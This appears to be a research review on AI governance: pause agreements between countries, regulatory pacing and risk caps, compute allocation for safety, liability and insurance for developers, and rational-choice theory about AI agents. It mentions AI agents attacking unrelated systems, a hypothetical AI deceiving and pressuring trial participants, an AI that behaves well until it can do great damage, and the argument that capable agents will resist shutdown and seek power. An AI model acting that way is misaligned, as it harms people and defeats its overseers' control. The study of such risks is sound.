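| Only the leader pauses, for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | 10% |

The countries continue safety research during these pauses. In the baseline, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a risk of 27 percent, hardly less than if the leader pauses alone. The benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, since a leader that pauses alone for more than a year is overtaken. A slower takeoff leaves much more risk after the same pause but barely affects the clock, which runs out after 19.1 months instead of 18.9.

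The large reductions in risk require a pause of two or three years, but in the baseline the agreement stops being worthwhile after about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China, which Gan uses as a test case, calls for a five-year pause.

The low probabilities also assume that the first country to finish makes the other's AI harmless. This assumption affects the risk more than the length of the takeoff does. If the second country's development continues and stays dangerous, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

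The agreement can also be weakened by a higher or lower risk from racing. The game's payoffs assume a 40 percent risk in an open race, half the simulated figure. At the simulated 80 percent, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. At a risk of 28 percent, countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts almost no time.

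Another assumption concerns what counts as successful cheating. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Cheating is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to coerce its rival.

Gan takes the growth of computing power as given. An agreement that also stopped the installation of new chips would halt that growth, and chip factories are easier to monitor than training runs. But such an agreement would also hold back ordinary uses of AI, so each government would have to give up more to take part.

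## How should a regulator set the pace when the danger is unknown?

A regulator that limits AI development must set a maximum pace, usually before anyone knows how dangerous the next systems will be. Evidence about the danger may arrive later. The best pace depends on whether that evidence comes from waiting or from using the technology, and economists disagree about which it is.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

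In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's harms over time, and that a sector that has adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it. Under these assumptions, gradual adoption is best. They also find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

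A small example shows why. Suppose that adopting a technology now instead of next year is worth 1 unit of output. There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, which everyone will know by next year, but early adopters will then be stuck with it. The harm starts at 0.3 units a year and grows at the rate $g$, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The expected loss from adopting now is

$$0.1\times\frac{0.3}{0.05-g}.$$

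The loss is 0.75 at 1 percent growth, so it is better to adopt now, but at 3 percent it rises to 1.5 and it is better to wait. Faster growth also makes a safe technology more valuable, but a society that waits a year gives up only the first year's benefit, whereas growth makes being stuck with a harmful technology worse in every later year. If the harm didn't grow with productivity, the loss would be 0.6 at any growth rate, and faster growth would no longer favour waiting.

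In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans considers the case where evidence about harms comes from using AI. This kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes. In the example, waiting would then cost 1 unit and leave the regulator just as ignorant. A trial in a tenth of the economy would do better. At 3 percent growth, it would earn 0.1 and have an expected loss of 0.15, for a net cost of 0.05, and everyone would learn whether to adopt.

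Trials are useful only when the failures they produce are small. They can reveal that an AI gives bad medical advice, but they do not help if the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe.

### A speed limit that works however companies learn

Both kinds of learning can happen at once, and a company may learn more than its regulator. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works under these conditions. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the company gives too much weight to the gains or too little to the harms. The regulator can use taxes, caps or both.

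An adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology by each date if it made the decision itself, using only its own information. It sets the cap at that level and updates it as evidence arrives. The company is free to stay below the cap.

No rule can guarantee society more than the regulator's own plan is worth, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets the regulator's plan. If the company stays below the cap despite its bias towards scaling up, it must see some value in waiting for more information. Society has more to lose from a harmful technology, so it gains from that caution too.

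If the number of technology levels is finite, then among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later. If the regulator might abandon a rule, a company might change its behaviour to influence the next one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume the worst case for how the company learns and how biased it is, but not for the danger itself, so the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is bad. Their model also has only one company, so no competitor can overtake it while it obeys the limit.

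### The pacing proposals of 2026

Proposals for actual rules came soon after an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) sets out four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power ("compute") to serve customers;
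- compute floors, such as at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes;
- a lag on research models, so that companies may use an AI for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier;
- a risk cap, such as 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group thinks the risk cap would be best if the government could run it well, because it rewards companies for using safer methods and not just for going slower. The group admits that a cap of 1 percent a month is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the event would be far worse.

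In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who works at a leading AI company, argues for slowing down. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Amodei argues that today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Gans's argument, since in both the useful evidence comes from systems that already exist.

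Amodei gives two reasons for urgency. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. It rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading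 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, calls the essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". The group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years, not one or two.

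Amodei also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the effect of such waits in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

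IFP, a think tank in Washington, instead proposes making the pace depend on thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and a deadline?

A regulator that caps risk may also need to promise that development won't fall so far behind that a rival takes the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a preprint by Gan, works out when a regulator can do both. This depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

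In Gan's scenario, takeoff at full speed again lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so takeoff can last at most 30 months. The hazard rate is capped at 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

Without safety research, the state risk from the final model alone would be 2.82 a month, at which catastrophe would arrive after 11 days on average. That is 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If a company puts all its compute into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fitted to the scenario. The total is

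$$5.8\times2.9\approx17\text{ months},$$

or 17.2 before rounding. If safety research is only $a$ times as productive as the fitted value, it takes $17.2/a$ months. This must fit into 30 months, so

$$a\ge\frac{17.2}{30}\approx0.57.$$

If research productivity were half the fitted value, the research would take 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises. Extra compute would only partly help. In the model, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 100 percent makes learning just 2.7 times as fast, because half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

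Productivity at 0.57 of the fitted value may still not be enough, since a company that spends everything on safety never builds the next model. Gan proposes that the company spend the first year on safety research alone. Compute quadruples during that year, so the company can then repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. With this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any plan works.

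At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the fitted scenario. But customers get no service for 30 months. Measured over five years, they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services, because most of that value comes later, when models are better and compute is plentiful. If safety research is more productive, cheaper plans become possible:

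| Plan | Productivity needed | Services lost over 2 years | Services lost over 5 years | Catastrophe risk at fitted productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| A year of safety research, then 5% of compute to safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |

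The third plan exceeds the cap at the fitted productivity, although its total risk is close to that of the second. Staying under the cap does not ensure that total risk is low. A hazard held at the cap for 30 months would produce a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk in Gan's first plan is much lower because the hazard approaches the cap only near the end.

These figures all depend on judgments. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent "for the sake of example" and guessed that a good risk cap would lower it to 40 percent. Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to those two numbers by treating the cap as a 12-month pause at the start.

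The answer depends heavily on the guessed risk at full speed. If the cap stays the same but that risk is 10 percent, the median in the latest survey of AI researchers, the final hazard is only about 4.4 times the cap. The same arithmetic then gives about 6 months of safety research, and the minimum productivity falls from 0.57 to 0.21.

### Should the slowdown come early or late?

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. It criticises fixed compute floors because most of the time they add comes earlier.

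In Gan's scenario, an early pause works better than a late one. Safety research done at the start protects every later model, and waiting is fairly safe while models are weak. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. By month 16 of 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because a dangerous model is already running and there is little future danger left to reduce.

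This disagreement is partly about whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones. If half the early knowledge becomes useless by the end and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts after about nine months. It leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The gain from waiting is small, and the hazard may rise above the cap before the pause begins.

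### Who should give up the compute?

More compute for safety means less for serving customers or for capability research, which develops stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares these two sources of extra safety compute by how much service customers lose. In its scenario, capability research starts with 50 percent of compute, safety with 5 percent and customer service with 45 percent.

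Taking compute from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking it from capability research causes a delay. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. If capability research gets a share $x$, development finishes after $t$ months, where

$$2^{t/12}-1=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\bigl(2^{18/12}-1\bigr).$$

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1. The AI Futures Project's floors would leave 5 percent for capability research, and development would then take about 33 months, three more than the deadline allows. The group expects published safety research to help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, which would shorten development to about 28 months.

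A delay gives safety research more time, but it postpones better services and the day when compute from capability research becomes available to customers. If customers could use all of that compute, taking compute for safety from customers would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.084 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 if it came from capability research. If customers could use none of it, capability research would be the better source, with a reduction of 0.111 per unit. The two sources are equally effective when customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute.

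That comparison assumes that half of compute goes to capability research. If the share is above 64 percent, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it frees. At Anthropic, at least 73 percent of spending on compute in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that a leading company may already be above that threshold.

How much safety customers gain depends on how much service they give up. If they lose 11.5 percent of their services during the development period, extra safety research lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Gan's first plan gives far more protection, but it reduces services over five years by 13 percent, compared with only about 0.4 percent here. It is best to use more of this safety compute early, when it protects against more of the danger ahead and customers would get less value from it.

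### Fixing the danger or fixing the compute

A risk cap fixes the hazard and lets the schedule vary. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays development by 12 months at the fitted productivity of safety research, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. Under rules that fix compute, development finishes on the same date however well safety research works, and the risk varies instead.

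If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors that use the full year of delay raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it adds comes near the end.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it, because compute keeps growing and the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster. But if a sudden burst of progress is dangerous in itself, the pause could increase the risk.

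In his comparison of prices and quantities, Weitzman argued that a regulator should generally limit the quantity of pollution if a small excess would do great harm, and set a price on it if too strict a limit would be very costly. With AI, both mistakes could be disastrous, because too much hazard could cause a catastrophe and too much delay could give the lead to a less careful rival. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends combining a hard cap on research compute, to deal with sudden dangers such as misalignment, with a progressive tax below the cap for more gradual ones.

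The rules also differ in what a regulator has to observe. Gan adjusted each of them to use a year of delay and tried it under ten different assumptions about how safety research works:

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | Change in catastrophe risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | How companies use compute, and what safety research they publish | −71 to −15 |
| Pause with safety research | That capability research has stopped and safety compute really goes to safety | −68 to −21 |
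| Lag on research models | Which model does the research | −36 to +12 |
| Risk cap | The hazard itself | −74 to +24 |

The risk cap has both the best and the worst result because it slows development mainly near the end, when extra time is valuable if safety research is going well but dangerous if it isn't. Compute floors and pauses that start safety research early are more dependable.

Compute is fairly easy to monitor, and cloud providers can tell whether customers are training models or using them. Telling safety research from capability research is much harder. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests making companies publish the code and results of their required safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety research,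 which would make it less relevant. The group would start by requiring a minimum of about 5 percent of compute for safety research and raise it if the system works.

To enforce a lag, auditors have to decide when a model is helping with AI research. A risk cap is even harder to enforce, because assessors must estimate the risk of events that haven't happened. AI researchers' estimates differ so widely that two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a company was breaking the cap. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a high one to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor leaves less room for such pressure or punishment, because it applies equally to every company and an auditor can check it against records.

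## Can liability, insurance or taxes make developers pay for the risk they create?

A government can charge a company for the harm it risks and let it decide what to build, instead of limiting how fast it develops AI. This is the standard remedy for an externality. A tax charges the company for the expected harm before a release, while liability makes it pay afterwards if the harm happens. If the company can always pay, both cost it the same on average.

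Suppose a release is worth $10 billion to a firm but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $50 billion, so a tax of that size would stop the release. Liability would also stop it if the firm could pay $5 trillion. But a firm with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected payment is only $1 billion and it would still go ahead with the release.

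Lawyers call such a firm "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that limited assets lead firms to take on activities they should avoid and to take too little care. In the example, a precaution that costs $2 billion and halves the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.5 billion in expected payments, so the firm skips it. The firm would need $1 trillion in assets before the threat of liability outweighed its gain from the release.

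The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, whereas under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. If the precaution cost $0.8 billion, the firm would reject it under strict liability, because it would save the firm only $0.5 billion, but adopt it under negligence, because it would save $1 billion. The firm would then go ahead with the release and owe nothing for any harm, even though the expected harm was still $25 billion.

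If the catastrophe kills everyone, no one is left to sue and the expected payment is zero, however rich the firm is.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he recommends punitive damages (payments beyond compensation) when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster.

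In Weil's example, an AI running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is therefore $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

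The $2 billion award fully covers the risk only if a near miss was certain. If the chance was one in ten, a firm deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay only $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Awards that large can again exceed what a firm owns. The firm in the first example can lose at most $100 billion, so the threat of an award outweighs its $10 billion gain only if the firm thinks the chance of a near miss is above 10 percent.

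The proposal therefore works best if dangerous systems usually fail in small ways first. Weil accepts that it works badly if developers expect few of these early failures. An AI that behaved well until it could do great damage would not produce any.

Developers might also learn to prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the full proposal, Weil suggests making damages depend on how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. This is difficult to estimate, but a jury would at least know how the system had failed, so it would have more information than a regulator deciding before deployment.

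American law would have to change. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at many times the compensation. In Weil's example, they would be 200 times the compensation. Courts also have no precedent for charging a company for a disaster that did not happen. Even to win ordinary compensation, a victim must usually name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and deciding not to build the system doesn't count. Weil wants legislatures to impose strict liability so that companies know the rules before they deploy their systems.

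Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove causation. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out a system that causes harm. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable, and suggests that openly published models may need direct regulation.

### What insurance can add

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company would have to convince an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover at an affordable price. This would give the insurer, a more cautious decision-maker, a role and make the company pay for the risk from the first day.

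Companies have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the firm with $100 billion in assets insured itself against a $5 trillion claim, 98 percent of the premium would go towards losses that it could not pay itself. Insurance also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out to California's advisers on AI in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, because a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has nothing to insure.

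Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can see what precautions they take. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes a person with $100,000 who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, a precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves this person $100 in expected losses. With $500,000 of cover and an insurer who can observe the precaution, the same precaution saves $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't observe it, the premium stays the same and insurance weakens the reason to be careful. Requiring a minimum level of assets may then work better, although it excludes some people whose activity would be worthwhile.

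Correlated losses are a separate problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same AI model and fail together, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer owes $10 billion about one year in a hundred. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 linked claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

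### Insurers and legislatures in 2026

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, published optional clauses that exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley went further, with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use or development of AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that many existing policies still cover losses involving AI. Some cyber insurers have explicitly added AI to their cover, though often with low limits.

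The insurance that developers themselves can buy is far too small to cover a catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, one hundred-thousandth of the $5 trillion in the example. The largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, but the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A strict insurance requirement could therefore amount to a ban.

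Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set a precedent by capping the liability of nuclear power companies and making them insure themselves up to the cap. Weil opposes this model for AI because, although it compensates victims, it removes the developer's financial reason to avoid the worst disasters. Weil thinks it suits nuclear power better because regulators know how to make a reactor safe.

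The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends strict liability to software, including AI, and gives member states until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The directive makes compensation easier to win, but it doesn't ensure that a developer could pay for a catastrophe. The United States, by contrast, still relied mainly on existing law on accidents and consumer protection in May 2026 (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). A year earlier, members of Congress had proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) criticised the proposal because it could block new forms of accountability without putting anything in their place. The Senate voted the moratorium down.

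### Liability when a rival would deploy anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) treats deployment as an investment option, the right to make an irreversible investment now or later. Uncertainty normally makes it worth waiting for more information, but in a race, a rival may deploy first. So a developer may deploy even if the catastrophe would harm it too, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

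Let $V$ be the value of a working AI to whoever deploys it, $I$ the cost of deployment and $\pi$ the probability that the AI is aligned. If it isn't, each of the two rivals loses $D$. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

$$\text{deploy first: }\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad \text{rival deploys first: }-(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Each prefers to deploy first whenever $V$ is above $I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only when

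$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Between these two values is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. For the two rivals together, deployment is worthwhile only if $V$ is higher still, because both would suffer the disaster and $D$ counts twice. With $I=10$ and a 90 percent chance of alignment, the thresholds for $V$ are:

| Loss to each rival, $D$ | A rival rushes to deploy | Worthwhile for the winner | Worthwhile for both together |
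|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11 | 67 | 122 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |

Doubling the disaster does nothing to slow the race, but it doubles the width of the suicide region from 56 to 111.

Now make the player that deploys pay an extra penalty $P$ if its AI causes a disaster. The loss no longer cancels, and deploying first is attractive only when

$$V>\frac{I+(1-\pi)P}{\pi}.$$

This matches the joint threshold when $P=2D$. An ordinary externality tax would charge the player only for the rival's loss, $D$, because its own loss would already deter it. Here its own loss does not deter it, because it expects the rival to inflict the same loss if it waits, so the penalty has to cover both losses. Smaller penalties still help, and $P=D$ is enough to rule out deployments that would be a bad gamble for the winner even before the penalty.

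Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin. The suggested alternative is a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Because that loss is certain, the deposit could be much smaller than Tan's penalty of $2D$. With $D=500$ and a 10 percent chance of disaster, a deposit of 100 would have the same effect as a penalty of 1,000. It would still be difficult to find someone who can certify that the system is safe.

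Another remedy is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed about 45 percent of it in this example, neither rival would deploy before deployment was worthwhile for the two rivals combined.

In Tan's model, a smaller AI disaster would not frighten developers into slowing down, despite many people's hopes. Developers would mainly learn from it that $D$ is large, and $D$ cancels. It could even speed up a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose the developer puts its own chance of alignment at 90 percent and its rival's at 89. When $D$ rises from 500 to 1,000, the value at which the developer rushes to deploy falls from 5.6 to zero, because stopping the rival now seems more important. A warning would help if it led governments to impose penalties or share the prize.

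This pessimism assumes that the rival is about to deploy at a similar level of risk. If both could wait, both would avoid the danger, and a frightening accident might persuade each that the other would hold back, as in the trust dilemmas between states. Tan's formulas also compare payoffs at a single moment and leave the value of waiting to future work. They explain why fear may fail to stop the last stage of a race, but they are weaker evidence about how a disaster would affect earlier stages.

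### When the firm and the regulator disagree

Liability can fail even if a firm is rich enough to pay. In the first example, suppose the firm puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, while the regulator puts it at 1 percent. The firm expects to pay $5 billion in damages, less than its $10 billion gain, so it releases the system.

Guerreiro and colleagues study this kind of disagreement in a two-period model. A developer can release an AI to everyone at once or first test it on a limited number of users. The regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is. The regulator can prevent a bad final release by setting a tax on expected harm high enough to take all the revenue, but such a tax doesn't reliably lead the developer to choose the right number of test users.

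Suppose that a test on a million users would certainly reveal how harmful the AI is, and that a smaller test's chance of revealing it is the square root of the number of users tested divided by a million. Reliable information is worth $100 million to society, and each test user adds $100 of expected net harm. The best test has 250,000 users. It has a 50 percent chance of success, so its expected benefit is $50 million and its expected net harm is $25 million.

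An optimistic developer might value the test's information at $200 million because it expects good results and a profitable release. If a tax made it pay the $100 per user, it would test on a million people. Raising its cost to $200 per user would bring the test back to 250,000 people, but a developer that valued the information at $100 million would then test on only 62,500. The regulator would need a different tax for each developer, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

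A limit of 250,000 users works for both developers, because neither would choose a smaller test on its own. After the test, the regulator approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI. In the model, this policy gives the best possible outcome, even when the developer has limited assets.

That result depends on judging welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right, the policy holds back a useful product. The result also depends on how the model is built. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. If the first serious failure would be a catastrophe, the regulator can't rely on a test and must approve or forbid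 the release using its own estimate of the danger.

### Which instrument suits which harm?

Liability works best when harms are small enough for the company to pay for, courts can trace them to the company, and the company knows more about its system than the regulator does. This is often true of bad advice from a chatbot. Under liability, the regulator doesn't have to predict the harm, and the company has a reason to look for precautions that no rule yet requires. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise favour liability when developers are much better informed and disagreement is limited.

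For rare, enormous harms, an up-front tax avoids the problem of collecting money after a disaster, but it requires a good estimate of the risk. If the regulator in the first example knows only that the chance of disaster is between 0.1 and 1 percent, the right tax could be from $5 billion to $50 billion. Weil thinks this makes AI a poor candidate for a tax, unlike carbon dioxide, which a regulator can measure by the ton.

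A safety standard can need much less information. The $2 billion precaution that halves the risk is worth requiring whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.08 percent, so the same regulator can require it with confidence. But standards work only for precautions that somebody already understands. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a list of rules could leave most of the danger in place.

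Licensing, which requires a company to get permission for each release, deals with that remaining danger directly. In the example, the regulator should refuse permission if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent, the level at which the expected harm equals the company's $10 billion gain. If the regulator knows only that the chance is between 0.1 and 1 percent, it can't be sure whether to refuse, but refusing wrongly costs at most $5 billion in expected value, while approving wrongly could cost $40 billion. The case for licensing is therefore strongest when the possible harm is irreversible and far larger than any company's assets.

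A government can combine these instruments, using liability for everyday harms and licences for the most dangerous systems, but some problems would remain whichever it uses. Foreign developers may be beyond the reach of its courts and regulators. Weil (2024) also points out in *The limits of liability* that liability alone is a poor way to provide public goods. A company that discovers a better safety method gains little from its rivals' use of it, so governments may also need to pay for safety research.

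## What does the theory of rational choice say about how artificial agents will behave?

Laws and treaties act on the people who build AI. Once a system acts by itself, the outcome also depends on what the system chooses, and decision theorists have tried to predict those choices from general principles of rationality. Their classic argument for expecting trouble goes back to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. It runs roughly like this:

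1. A highly capable agent will not let others exploit it.
2. An agent that avoids exploitation acts as if it maximises expected utility.
3. For most utility functions, staying switched on and gaining resources raise expected utility.
4. A highly capable agent will therefore probably resist shutdown and seek power, whatever its final goal.

In this literature, saying that an agent "prefers" X to Y usually means that it reliably chooses X when it could have either, whether or not it has conscious wishes.

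### From avoiding losses to maximising utility

The second step draws on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome some probability. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
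- **Transitivity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.

There is then a utility function such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. The agent can choose as if it were maximising expected utility without calculating it.

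The theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to meet the four conditions, so philosophers try to supply one with money-pump arguments. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If this person has A and will pay $1 for each swap to something they prefer, they will swap A for C, C for B and B for A. They then have A again but are $3 poorer.

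This is a good argument against cycles, but incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A, because A+ is A with a small bonus, but ranks neither against B. It isn't indifferent between A and B, because then the bonus would make it prefer A+ to B. The agent starts with A+ and has no objection to trading it for B, or to then trading B for A. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A when it could have kept A+.

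The agent can avoid this loss without ranking B against A or A+. Before trading, it considers the possible final outcomes, which are A+, B and A. It rules out A because A+ is available and better, picks A+ or B at random, and sticks to its plan. If it picked B, it refuses the later offer of A. A simpler rule, to trade only for something strictly better, also works here but fails in other cases. If an agent starts with A and can swap it for B, then B for A+, this rule makes it refuse the first swap and miss the improvement. An agent that plans ahead would again rule out A and end with A+ or B.

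People have cited various theorems as proof that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk choosing a strategy that is worse than another available to it. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley argues that none of these theorems proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences loses anything.

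Critics replied that completeness is a reasonable assumption, and that nobody had described a powerful and useful system without it. They also argued that an agent that acts consistently with its past choices will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has traded A+ for B, it must refuse to trade B for A, just as if it ranked B above A. This second argument has some force for an agent with a long memory that repeatedly faces the same options. But two copies of the agent could settle into different rankings, so an outsider could not predict what either would choose just from knowing that both avoid losses.

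According to Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects three claims: that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected utility. For example, a chess program that always resigned would be maximising a utility function that values resigning. Without some information about the utility function, the claim that an AI maximises expected utility rules out almost no behaviour.

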